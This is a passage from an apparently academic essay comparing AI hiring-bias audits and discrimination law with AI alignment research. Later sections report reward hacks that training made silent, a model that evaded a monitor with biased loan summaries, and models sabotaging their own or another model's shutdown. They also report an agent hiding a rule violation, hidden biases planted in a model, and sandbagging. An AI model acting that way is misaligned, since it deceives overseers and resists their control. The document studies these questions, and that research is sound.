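Kim and Eisler cite a hiring experiment as evidence that even language models are consistent. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) generated about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 kinds of entry-level job. They drew each applicant's work history, education and skills at random from realistic data and added a name that suggested a race and a sex. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 then scored every résumé from 0 to 100. Since the qualifications were random, any difference in scores between groups that was too large to be chance had to come from the names.

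The researchers treated 80 points as the cutoff for being hired, which about 35% of the résumés reached. Compared with white men who had similar résumés, the other groups did as follows:

| Group | Average score | Chance of reaching 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 points | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.22 points | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.30 points | −1.4 percentage points |

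In their 2025 version, An and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found differences in hiring chances of about 1 to 3 percentage points. They write in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) that all five models favored women and most of them penalized Black men.

These gaps would easily pass the four-fifths rule. If 35% of white men reach the cutoff, then 33.6% of Black men and 36.7% of Black women do, a ratio of 0.92. But if the four groups were about equal in size, the gap between Black and white men would be roughly six standard errors. An audit by race alone would have missed most of that gap. Black candidates as a whole scored only 0.07 points below white candidates, because Black women scored higher than white women.

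In the 2024 version of their paper, at least, An and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score the résumés once, then repeated their statistical analysis on 500 random samples, each containing 20% of the data. Kim and Eisler instead describe the models as evaluating the résumés 500 times. The repeated analysis is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on a few odd résumés, but not that the model would give the same scores next month. An and colleagues caution that they tested it at a single point in time.

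Other audits have reached different results:

- *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier audits of a single version of ChatGPT. One found extensive racial and gender bias in résumé screening. The other found neither, but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation.
- Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found that models slightly favored women and nonwhite candidates, which agrees with An and colleagues about women but not about Black men.
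- Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* reports that when language models retrieved résumés to match job descriptions, they preferred white-associated names in 85.1% of cases.

The gap can depend on context even within one experiment. GPT-3.5's preference for women was stronger for applicants from California and New York than for those from Florida, Georgia and Texas, and its penalty for Black men seemed weaker there. Five states are too few to show that politics caused these differences.

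Kim and Eisler are right that a fixed model with fixed instructions is much easier for an expert to test than a manager is. But the result applies only to that version, those instructions and applicants like the ones in the test. If a vendor updates its model every month, an audit in March is weak evidence about a rejection in June, and nobody can rerun the June version unless somebody kept a copy. Flatness is also doubtful when several systems share the work. In the auction example, the screener would pass any test of its own results because the gap arose before anyone applied.

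Audits that use fictitious applicants can also miss disparate impact. The original screener in the hiring example never looked at names, so an audit like An and colleagues' would have found nothing wrong with it. Its 16-point gap came from employment records, which differed between the real groups but would not differ between fictitious groups with randomly assigned histories. Changing only the names on résumés can reveal unequal treatment, but measuring disparate impact requires real applicants or realistic imitations of them.

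### Searching for a less discriminatory model

*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that many different models can be equally accurate on the same prediction problem while making their mistakes about different people, and that some will exclude fewer members of a protected group. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. The paper concludes that when a system has a disparate impact, there is almost always an equally good model with less of one. It therefore rejects the common assumption that each problem has one best model, so that any reduction in disparity must reduce accuracy.

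An employer can look for such a model by training many and comparing them. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) tried this on the 1994 census data in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* They trained up to 100 models of the same type on random resamples of the data, measured each one's disparity on separate data, and kept the one with the smallest. They then tested the chosen model on a third set of data that they had not used for training or choosing. The more models they trained, the lower the chosen model's disparity tended to be on this third set, and the model was no less useful.

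Black and colleagues want the law to require a company defending a model with a disparate impact to show that it made a reasonable search for alternatives before using the model. That raises the question of when the company may stop searching. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* suggests an economic answer, which is to keep training models as long as another round is expected to reduce disparity enough to be worth it.

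A company might reply that its model is already so accurate that any change would make it worse. Laufer and colleagues work out when this could be true. They measure a model's usefulness as the share of good candidates it selects minus the share of bad candidates it selects (a company that minds bad hires more can give the second number extra weight). Suppose there are 500 people in each group, and 250 in one and 200 in the other would do the job well. A perfect model selects exactly those 450 and scores 1. To equalize the rates at the lowest cost, it could also select 50 unsuitable people from the second group. There are 550 unsuitable people altogether, so its score becomes

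1 − 50/550 ≈ 0.91

Any model that scores 0.91 or less therefore has an alternative with equal selection rates that is at least as useful. A model that accepts 80% of the good candidates and 20% of the bad ones scores only 0.60. But the calculation assumes that someone already knows who would do well, so it doesn't show that anyone could train a model to make the alternative choices.

Finding the least discriminatory model can also take an impractical amount of computing. Laufer and colleagues prove that the problem belongs to a class with no known fast general method. They also prove that a company with full information can get as close as it likes to the least discriminatory model without this difficulty, so the difficulty would excuse such a company only if the law required it to find the very best model.

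The more serious problem is judging an alternative once someone has found it. An applicant's expert could propose a rule that selects everyone in the old data who turned out well and every new applicant. This rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new data, but it is useless. Any court would reject it, but Laufer and colleagues warn that no clear line separates this example from ordinary machine learning, since a sufficiently flexible model can also memorize its training data. Engineers normally guard against this by testing on data they have set aside. In court, the experts may have already seen all the data, leaving none for such a test. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by the performance one could reasonably expect from it in future, and suggest treating complicated models with more suspicion.

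Another difficulty is that some outcomes become known only after a model has been chosen. Suppose an employer has two models that look identical in development and picks one arbitrarily. A year later, the record of actual applicants shows that the other would have excluded fewer people. That is a good reason to switch models, but not to blame the employer for its original choice. Laufer and colleagues leave the courts to resolve this tension.

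Applicants may be unable to show that an employer had a less discriminatory alternative to its model. According to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025), straightforward ways of finding an alternative require the trained model, a large part of its training data, or both. Outcomes are also missing for the people an employer rejected, since nobody knows how they would have done the job. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a statistical test for whether a better model exists. The test starts by assuming that none exists, so it will tend to favor the employer when data are scarce.

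All these searches keep the same prediction target, so an employer could train a thousand models to imitate its old managers and never find one that predicts how long people stay.

### Would the same search work for alignment?

The corresponding question for alignment is whether a developer could have trained an equally capable model that did less harm. Sometimes the answer is clearly yes. A developer who knew that moving a few coins made the CoinRun agent more reliable, but still left every coin at the far right, would have trouble justifying that choice.

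The comparison is harder when the harm is rare. Suppose two ways of training a coding agent produce models that both complete 70% of their tasks. In 10,000 test sessions each, the first model deletes a user's files 12 times and the second does so 3 times. The second model's rate is a quarter of the first's, but the difference is only about 2.3 standard errors. Interviews are common enough that 1,000 applicants can settle the question, whereas 20,000 sessions leave some doubt about the deletions. A developer should probably choose the second model anyway if it costs no more, since little would be lost if the difference turned out to be chance.

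Showing that two models are "equally capable" is also harder for general assistants than for screeners with one job, because one assistant may match the other at coding but be worse at medicine. A developer also can't assume that a safer method will work on its own model, since inoculation prompting helped in one experiment and made no measurable difference in another. The comparison has to come after the last stage of training, because later training can turn an apparent improvement into a harm, as it did when Jose and Stastny used documents that presented reward hacking as useful.

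Alignment has an equivalent of the less discriminatory alternative, but only where people can agree on what counts as harm and as equal performance. This equivalent is simpler in one respect, because it doesn't require comparing groups. But alignment has no counterpart to the four-fifths rule to indicate how much harm should prompt a search for an alternative.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

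Counting harmful results can reveal more than their number. If someone runs a model many times on the same question, its errors may all point the same way or scatter. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this to ask whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting inconsistently. They start from a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

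Bias here means a consistent error in any direction, not prejudice. Variance is the spread of the results around their average. Suppose an applicant deserves a score of 80. One model gives 70 every time, so its average squared error is 100, all from bias. Another gives 70 half the time and 90 the other half. Its average squared error is also 100, but its average score is correct, so the error is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

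The researchers tested several models released in 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Because harder questions take longer, they also compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were more scattered. This could still be due to the questions, since a long argument may make more of the wrong answers look plausible.

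In one family of models, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues predict that the failures of advanced systems on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a blog post by RobertM, argues that a model may still pursue harmful goals even if nearly all its error is variance. It gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. By the paper's measure, a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that it would still be better if a model's wrong goals differed from one run to the next. In the discussion below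 the post, the authors conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured, and that some of their writing overstated what it meant for alignment.

The critic has the better argument about goals, but the measure is useful for choosing a fix. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and the bias didn't change. An employer could do the same with résumé scores. Averaging 30 scores for each applicant would make the ranking less random, but Black men would still lose 0.3 points on average, and fixing that would require a different model or different instructions. Averaging also can't undo what an agent has already done, such as deleting the files.

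Hägele and colleagues also divide bias into two parts, much as Shah and colleagues separate goal misgeneralization from specification gaming. Outcomes alone aren't enough to tell the two parts apart, because doing so requires knowing the training objective. Hägele and colleagues thought the objectives in their own tasks were sound, but they worry that bias from badly specified objectives would come to dominate the errors of capable models trained on them.

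A consistent error doesn't prove that a model has a wrong goal. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question 30 times may just lack knowledge of chemistry.

### What a clean record leaves open

If a developer runs 3,000 tests and sees no failures, it can be about 95% confident that the failure rate in similar situations is below 1 in 1,000. Even if its requests resemble the tests, a model that handles a million requests a day could still fail nearly 1,000 times daily. Sohl-Dickstein points out that a deceptive model, which hides its real aim, would count as biased because it would consistently achieve the wrong outcome. But a developer could measure this bias only if the tests included a situation in which the model acted on that aim.

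Many models can have the same accuracy, which is called model multiplicity or, as Laufer and colleagues mention, "underspecification". This gives fairness researchers hope, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to infer a model's goal from its results. For example, testing an agent on another million CoinRun levels with the coin at the far right wouldn't show whether it seeks the coin or just runs right.

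The same thing could happen in the hiring example. Suppose one screener selects people who have held a similar job, and another selects people who live near the office. Among these 1,000 applicants, both select the same 320 people, 170 from group A and 150 from group B, so both have a ratio of 0.88. They also predict equally well how long people stay. Then the employer opens a second office in a neighborhood where almost everyone belongs to group A. The first screener works much as before, but the second rejects nearly everyone in group B. No audit of interviews at the first office could have shown which screener the employer had, because both would have selected the same people there.

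## How can the reason behind a model's behavior be tested?

The employer could have found out which of the two screeners it had before it opened the second office. It only had to change the home addresses on some old applications and run the screener again. If the results changed, the screener was selecting people who lived nearby.

Lawyers trying to prove disparate treatment also look for the reason behind a decision. They compare the rejected applicant with others, question the employer's stated reasons, and examine records of how it made the decision. Someone investigating a model can do all of this and, unlike a lawyer investigating a hiring manager, can also alter the model's internal workings.

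### Changing one thing in an application

A counterfactual test changes one feature of the input, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether the decision changes. It turns the but-for test from *Bostock* into an experiment. Suppose an expert tests the model that had learned to penalize names and addresses suggesting group B by replacing them in the applications with ones typical of group A. The applicants would regain the 30 lost interviews, which would show that apparent group membership affected the model's decisions.

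The feature can be a dialect as well as a name. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examines African American English and reports the finding summarized in its title.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that a short instruction not to discriminate removed racial and gender bias in language models only when the prompts were unrealistically simple. Early tests had suggested that such an instruction was enough. Karvonen and Marks took 111 real IT résumés and varied the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. With simple prompts, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as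 the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The racial gap for Mistral Small (24 billion parameters) grew from 2 to 11 percentage points.

An instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates could also produce a gap. The gaps reached 12 points and always favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. To test whether phrases about diversity in Meta's description of its culture were responsible, Karvonen and Marks deleted them, but the gaps stayed about the same. The direction makes no legal difference, because after *Ames* a white man who lost an interview this way faces no heavier burden than anyone else.

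These gaps were hard to predict. When GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered only yes or no, Meta's description produced a racial gap of 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the models had to give their reasoning first, but returned when they also had to be highly selective. An employer that tested one version of its prompt and used another could easily reach the wrong conclusion about its system.

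Karvonen and Marks had to decide in advance which traits to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated that step. They showed a language model 30 sample applications and asked it to list features that might influence a decision. They used another prompt to produce two versions of each application, one with a listed feature and one without it, and had the model being tested judge both. They tried this on seven models with 1,336 résumés, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications.

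A feature matters if the changed decisions mostly go one way. Suppose 1,000 pairs of résumés differ only in the applicant's apparent sex. The model treats both versions alike in 910 pairs, accepts only the woman in 60, and accepts only the man in 30. The gap is 30 in 1,000, or 3 percentage points. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no answers, compares the two kinds of change:

(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10

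If sex made no difference, chance would produce a value this large about 0.16% of the time. That is convincing if only one feature is tested, but testing 100 irrelevant features at the usual 5% threshold should produce about five false alarms. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide the threshold by the number of features. With 100 features, the threshold would be 0.05%, and this gap would not pass because its probability of 0.16% is higher.

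The invented numbers also show why a single pair proves little. The model accepted only the man in 30 pairs even though it favored women overall, and some of the 60 pairs in which it accepted only the woman could be just as accidental. The test can show that sex influences the model's decisions, but not which applicants it rejected because of their sex.

In the hiring task, five of the seven models favored women and five favored applicants with names associated with Black Americans, typically by 3 to 5 points. The method also found preferences that earlier researchers hadn't looked for. Two versions of Google's Gemma favored loan applications written in a formal tone. QwQ-32B favored applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages. All seven models date from 2025, so newer ones may have different preferences.

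Arcuschin and colleagues leave it to the user to judge whether these preferences are wrong. Formal writing might be reasonable to value, or it might be a proxy for national origin. Their method can't find a bias that isn't on its list of features. About a third of the effects they report have confidence intervals that include zero, so the pattern across models is more trustworthy than any single figure.

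### When the written reasons leave something out

In a *McDonnell Douglas* case, the employee tries to show that the employer's stated reason is a pretext. Many language models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A counterfactual test can show whether the chain of thought leaves out something that affected the decision.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed. Race and sex never appeared as factors in the model's reasoning about these résumés. Some of the 63 decisions may have changed by chance, in which case race and sex were not factors. But chance is unlikely to explain all of them, because the model selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often in this experiment.

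Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one, treating the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem, and approved the other, concluding that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Over 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

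Discrimination lawyers use similar evidence. Percy Green's best proof of pretext would have been a white employee who did something equally serious and kept his job. With a model, an investigator can create that comparison by submitting pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's religion. Discrediting the stated reason was not enough in *Hicks*, but these tests do more than that. With enough pairs, the influence of religion is much easier to isolate.

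An incomplete chain of thought is less like pretext when it comes to honesty, because it needn't be a lie. It may be closer to the sincere but mistaken explanation of the supervisor in Krieger's research. Arcuschin and colleagues don't try to decide which it is, because someone who monitors only the written reasoning will miss the bias either way.

A model's response can also mention a trait without stating that it affected the decision. One race-related feature came up in 67.5% of initial responses from xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Grok's loan decisions sometimes noted an applicant's background and then called it irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues count such a denial as a mention, so their method doesn't flag the bias as unstated even if the trait still affects the decision. A court would not accept an employer's denial alone as proof that race played no part.

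Arcuschin and colleagues tested how much their audit misses by planting biases in a Gemma model. They instructed the model to favor or disfavor 20 features, one at a time. In half of the 80 test cases, they also told it to keep the bias out of its reasoning. The audit caught 34 of the 40 secret biases and got the direction right every time. It missed the other six because it misclassified ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the bias. It correctly classified all 40 openly stated biases.

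That is a good result for an audit that uses only a model's inputs and outputs. But each planted bias concerned one feature of an application and affected a yes-or-no decision. A hidden objective that a model learned in training and that affected its behavior only in rare situations would probably be much harder to find.

Researchers disagree about how much these omissions should worry people who rely on written reasoning. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, think their team at Google DeepMind has helped move the field away from the belief that chains of thought are often unfaithful. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of task. A model can judge a résumé without writing anything down, so its reasoning may only rationalize a decision it would have made anyway. On a hard problem, as Karvonen and Marks point out, it may need the written steps to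 reach an answer. Monitoring should therefore work better for a complicated plan than for a quick judgment about a person, such as a job applicant.

### Editing the model's representation of race

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop race and sex from influencing decisions by editing the models themselves. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of those numbers, and moving along the direction makes the concept more or less prominent. The researchers found a direction for race, and another for sex, in three steps:

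1. They ran the model on artificial cases that differed in the person's race and averaged the activations for each group.
2. They took the difference between the two averages and rescaled it to get a direction, u.
3. They calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.

When the edited model processes a résumé, a formula moves every activation v to the midpoint:

new v = v − (v·u − b) × u

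Here v·u is the activation's position along the race direction. Suppose the average position is 3 for white applicants and 1 for Black applicants, so b is 2. An activation at 2.8 moves down by 0.8, and one at 1.1 moves up by 0.9. Both end up at 2, and nothing else about them changes.

The researchers tried this on four models whose parameters anyone can download. The edit cut every gap to less than 2.5 percentage points, and most to less than 1, in the same realistic prompts where written warnings had failed. Two of the models lost less than half a point on a standard knowledge test, but the smallest, Gemma 3 12B, lost 3.7 points.

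The edit is also evidence about why the models had favored some applicants. In one experiment, Karvonen and Marks added membership in a college's alumni network to anonymized résumés. The models favored graduates of Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over graduates of Georgetown and Emory. Differences between the colleges other than race could have explained this preference. But the edit removed most of the gap, even though the researchers had built it from unrelated cases about race and gender. This suggests the models had inferred race from the college.

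Karvonen and Marks changed the network itself, which gives better evidence than swapping group scores in an imitation of a network, as Lohaus and colleagues did. But the conclusion depends on what the direction represents. If the names in the artificial cases suggested social class as well as race, the edit may have removed the influence of both. An applicant who wanted to use this method in court would also need access to the model's parameters, which a counterfactual test doesn't require.

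### What training records can explain

Training records may explain why a model's reasoning leaves something out. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives results from a small training run, separate from its released models, that accidentally penalized shortcuts, or reward hacks, in the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

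Suppose the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, from 1,000 to 1,260. Silent hacks would then have increased from 112 to about 459, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. Someone who tracked the model's vocabulary would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

In a comparable run, Google hid the model's thoughts, and talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the silence, rather than the shortcuts becoming so routine that the model stopped mentioning them. An employer that punished managers for mentioning race in their hiring notes, but never checked whom they hired, could expect similar silence.

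Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe an experiment in which training produced something even closer to a pretext. One copy of a language model summarized loan applications, and a second copy read the summaries and made the decisions. The experimenters rigged the rewards to favor certain nationalities, but a monitor penalized any summary that mentioned nationality. The first copy learned to describe applicants from disfavored countries in more critical language. Anyone who read one of these summaries would have seen a harsh assessment with no sign that nationality was involved, but the reward records show why the assessment was harsh.

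Such records can show how a model could have acquired a tendency, but they can't establish that the tendency affected a particular applicant. They also may not reveal where the tendency came from. When Anthropic searched its training data after Claude models had broken into real systems, it could not identify a single root cause.

### Did the models want to avoid being shut down?

Alignment researchers have used similar methods to test for more alarming motives. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, the research group Palisade gave models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut down their machine. Some of OpenAI's models sabotaged the shutdown. Clearer instructions made this less common but did not stop it. One possible explanation was that the models had acquired a drive to survive.

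Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a 2025 attempt to check that explanation. The researchers built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran it 1,000 times with each of several sets of instructions:

| Situation | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to allow the shutdown | 84% |
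| Clear statement that the shutdown takes priority over the math | 100% |
| The same, plus a statement that a newer model will replace Gemini | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the math is finished | 100% |

The researchers counted any action other than immediate compliance as a failure, including looking through the files or trying to submit answers early, so the 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93% of shutdowns. They also read the model's reasoning. When Gemini failed to comply despite the warning, it always wrote that it had to finish its task or save its progress. In 89% of those cases, it also considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

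Some of the apparent resistance was a failed attempt to obey. Gemini sometimes stopped acting altogether because it interpreted stopping as the way to accept a shutdown, so the clearer instructions also included a direction to keep requesting the next problem. DeepMind concluded that the model had received conflicting instructions and that the experiment offers little evidence of a wish to survive.

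Palisade doesn't think ambiguity can fully explain the resistance. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, stricter instructions lowered resistance in most models, but in xAI's Grok 4 it rose from 93% to 97%. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Palisade reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and substantial differences between them. DeepMind tested Palisade's clearer prompts in its own setup and found them less effective than the prompts DeepMind had written. DeepMind's prompts also produced full compliance from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. DeepMind's explanation therefore seems to fit those three models, but it has not been shown to cover Grok 4.

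The last row of the table works like the behavioral test for intention. Once Gemini had finished the math, it no longer avoided the shutdown, so it apparently did not value staying on for its own sake. But under the formal definitions of intention, an agent intends its means as well as its ends, so a model that disables a shutdown script to finish some math problems intends to prevent the shutdown.

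A commenter on DeepMind's post made the related objection that a model needs no survival instinct to resist a shutdown, because staying on is useful for almost any task. The commenter added that an explicit instruction may suppress that reasoning in one case without removing it. Another commenter replied that the model had only drawn a narrow inference about one task, and that the experiment was no longer evidence of any general drive. The reply is right about this experiment, but an agent that resists shutdown only to finish its work could still be dangerous if people give it long tasks and forget to specify what takes priority.

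### Chimpanzees, stick insects and scheming

In the 1970s, several researchers believed they had taught apes to use language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results from his chimpanzee, Nim, but when he reviewed recordings of Nim's sessions, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

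Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, see the same mistakes in research on "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. They say this research relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, has unclear theories and exaggerates its interpretations. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit and deceived him into solving a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

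The results of other experiments have simpler explanations. In one study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did, which is evidence that models follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues also argue that a model given conflicting instructions about a shutdown resembles one told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better. People would not take inconsistent dessert recommendations as a sign that the model might cause human extinction.

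They ask for better experiments because they take the risk of scheming seriously. Some later evidence addresses part of their criticism. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found almost no self-preserving sabotage once it removed language stressing the importance of the model's goal. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz reported that models sabotaged the shutdown of other models, and Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that their prompts contained no such language. In one scenario, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for another model with which it had a history of friendly interaction.

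*Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a less contrived case, an agent from an official tutorial by Google and its subsidiary Kaggle. After one of its tools returned an unexpected response, the agent broke an explicit rule and concealed this from the user. In its chain of thought, the agent identified the rule and a way to comply with it, and discussed hiding the violation. This is good evidence that the behavior doesn't require an elaborate fictional plot, though it is weak evidence of how common the behavior is.

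Better controls would not remove every difficulty. Smith and colleagues point out that deception takes different forms. A stick insect fools predators with its body and has no plan. A dog may whine at the door when it only wants to play outside, perhaps because whining has worked before. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. To build a detector for strategic deception, researchers need examples like the poker player's bluff, but a language model's behavior may look the same whether it comes from a plan or a habit.

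Role-play also makes intent harder to test. In one test of honesty, the prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents, and the president asks whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer with stage directions about its rigid posture and unwavering eyes, so it was arguably writing fiction. In another test, a user explained that the correct answer to a biology question would help build a weapon, and asked for a single letter in reply. Gemma gave the wrong letter but then openly wrote that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which suggests it may not have been trying to deceive the user.

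Reading a model's chain of thought doesn't solve the labeling problem either. Smith and colleagues accept that a chain of thought that states an intention to deceive is usually good evidence of deception for current models. But if researchers label only those cases as deceptive, they will count every unstated deception as honest and won't know whether their detector can find it. Models may also recognize a test and behave differently in it, as *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found.

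These doubts weaken claims about scheming much more than they weaken claims about discrimination. An investigator can use paired applications to show that a model treats applicants differently because of their religion, without knowing whether the model has beliefs or plans. The applicant loses the loan whether or not the model has them. Scheming, by definition, involves strategy, so a consistent difference in behavior isn't enough to prove it.

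The loan summaries fall between the two. They clearly disadvantaged some nationalities, but Smith and colleagues suspect that the model had learned a reflex and was not planning to fool the monitor. To help test this, the researchers could tell the first copy that the second now ignores critical language and looks only at an applicant's income. If the first copy kept writing harsh summaries, that would suggest a reflex. If it instead began to understate the incomes of disfavored applicants, without further training, the case for a plan would be much stronger.

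## Who is responsible for misbehavior that nobody designed?

An applicant denied an interview by software may never learn whether the software was following a plan. Courts can sometimes avoid that question by asking about the people who wrote or ran the software. This approach worked in a Singapore case about a simple trading program, but it is harder to apply when nobody chose the harmful behavior.

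### The programmer's state of mind

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whether 13 cryptocurrency trades should stand. Computer programs had made the trades in April 2017 without anybody watching.

Quoine ran a trading platform and also supplied most of the offers on it. It changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges, so its own offers stopped. With few offers left, the platform's software calculated that two customers might be unable to repay their loans, and it automatically bought the ether, a cryptocurrency, that they owed at the best price available. Another trader, B2C2, had offered that price, about 10 bitcoin for 1 ether, when the market rate was around 0.04. B2C2 received 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

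Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had chosen the price of 10. His program calculated each offer from the other offers on the platform and could not run without them, so he gave it an artificial starting price. Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 had taken advantage of them. This defense required B2C2 to have known about the mistake, or to have had reason to know about it and behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over.

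The majority therefore asked whether Boonen, when he wrote the program, knew or should have known that only someone acting under a mistake would accept such a price, and whether he was trying to profit from that. It agreed with the trial judge that he wasn't. Boonen had thought such trades unlikely, and had set the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The version of Quoine's defense that required actual knowledge would have failed anyway, because the customers' mistake was about how the platform would work, not about the terms of the contract. The majority left open whether the version based on unconscionable behavior also requires a mistake about terms.

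For the majority, it was enough that a programmer foresaw the type of mistake, even if he did not foresee the exact accident. The majority also counted anything he learned after writing the program. If Boonen had discovered before the trades that customers were about to buy by mistake, and had left the program running to profit from it, that knowledge would have counted against B2C2.

Jonathan Mance, one of the five judges, dissented. According to *Algorithmic contracts*, a note in the Singapore Law Review, he would have let a court set a contract aside if the mistake would be obvious to a reasonable person. His test would be easier to apply to a program that had learned its prices, because the test doesn't depend on what the programmer was thinking.

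### When nobody chose the number

The court stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input. Many trained models are deterministic in this sense too. A hiring screener with fixed parameters can give the same résumé the same score every time. Boonen's state of mind was informative because he had picked the number himself and could tell a judge why, not because his program was deterministic. *NON-DETERMINISTIC ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE SYSTEMS AND THE FUTURE OF THE LAW*, an article on mistaken contracts in Singapore, attributes each step of a deterministic program to a decision by its programmer, which is true of Boonen's program but not of the screener.

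In the hiring example, nobody decided that applicants with gaps in employment should be denied interviews. If a judge asked the engineer why the model rejects people with gaps, she could truthfully answer that she trained it to match the old managers' decisions. That explains the training, but she may never have known about the gaps.

Boonen had also designed B2C2's software almost alone. The law firm Kingsley Napley expected the inquiry to be much harder when a team of programmers had written the software. A trained model may involve one person who collected the records, another who chose the objective, a vendor, and an employer that switched the model on. Perhaps none of them knew what the others were doing.

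SCL's *Explainable machine learning* suggests that the programmer's knowledge may be the wrong test for decisions made by machine learning. It also quotes a remark from the UK Supreme Court that judges are used to identifying "the governing mind of a corporation" and will no doubt do the same for robots. But a corporation's governing mind belongs to people whom a court can question, and the remark doesn't explain what judges would look for in a robot.

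The rule about later knowledge still works for learned behavior, because people can discover what a model does without having chosen it.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The American test case is a suit against Workday, a software vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023 after being rejected for more than 100 jobs he had applied for through its platform. Workday asked Judge Rita Lin to dismiss the case because it was not the employer for any of those jobs.

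In July 2024, Judge Lin let most of Mobley's lawsuit against Workday go ahead. Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination define an employer to include its agents. Lin reasoned that employers had allegedly handed Workday a task they traditionally do themselves, rejecting applicants at the first stage, and that it made no difference whether a program or a person did the rejecting. She distinguished this from software that applies an employer's own criteria by rote. She rejected Mobley's other theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not shown that it found workers for employers.

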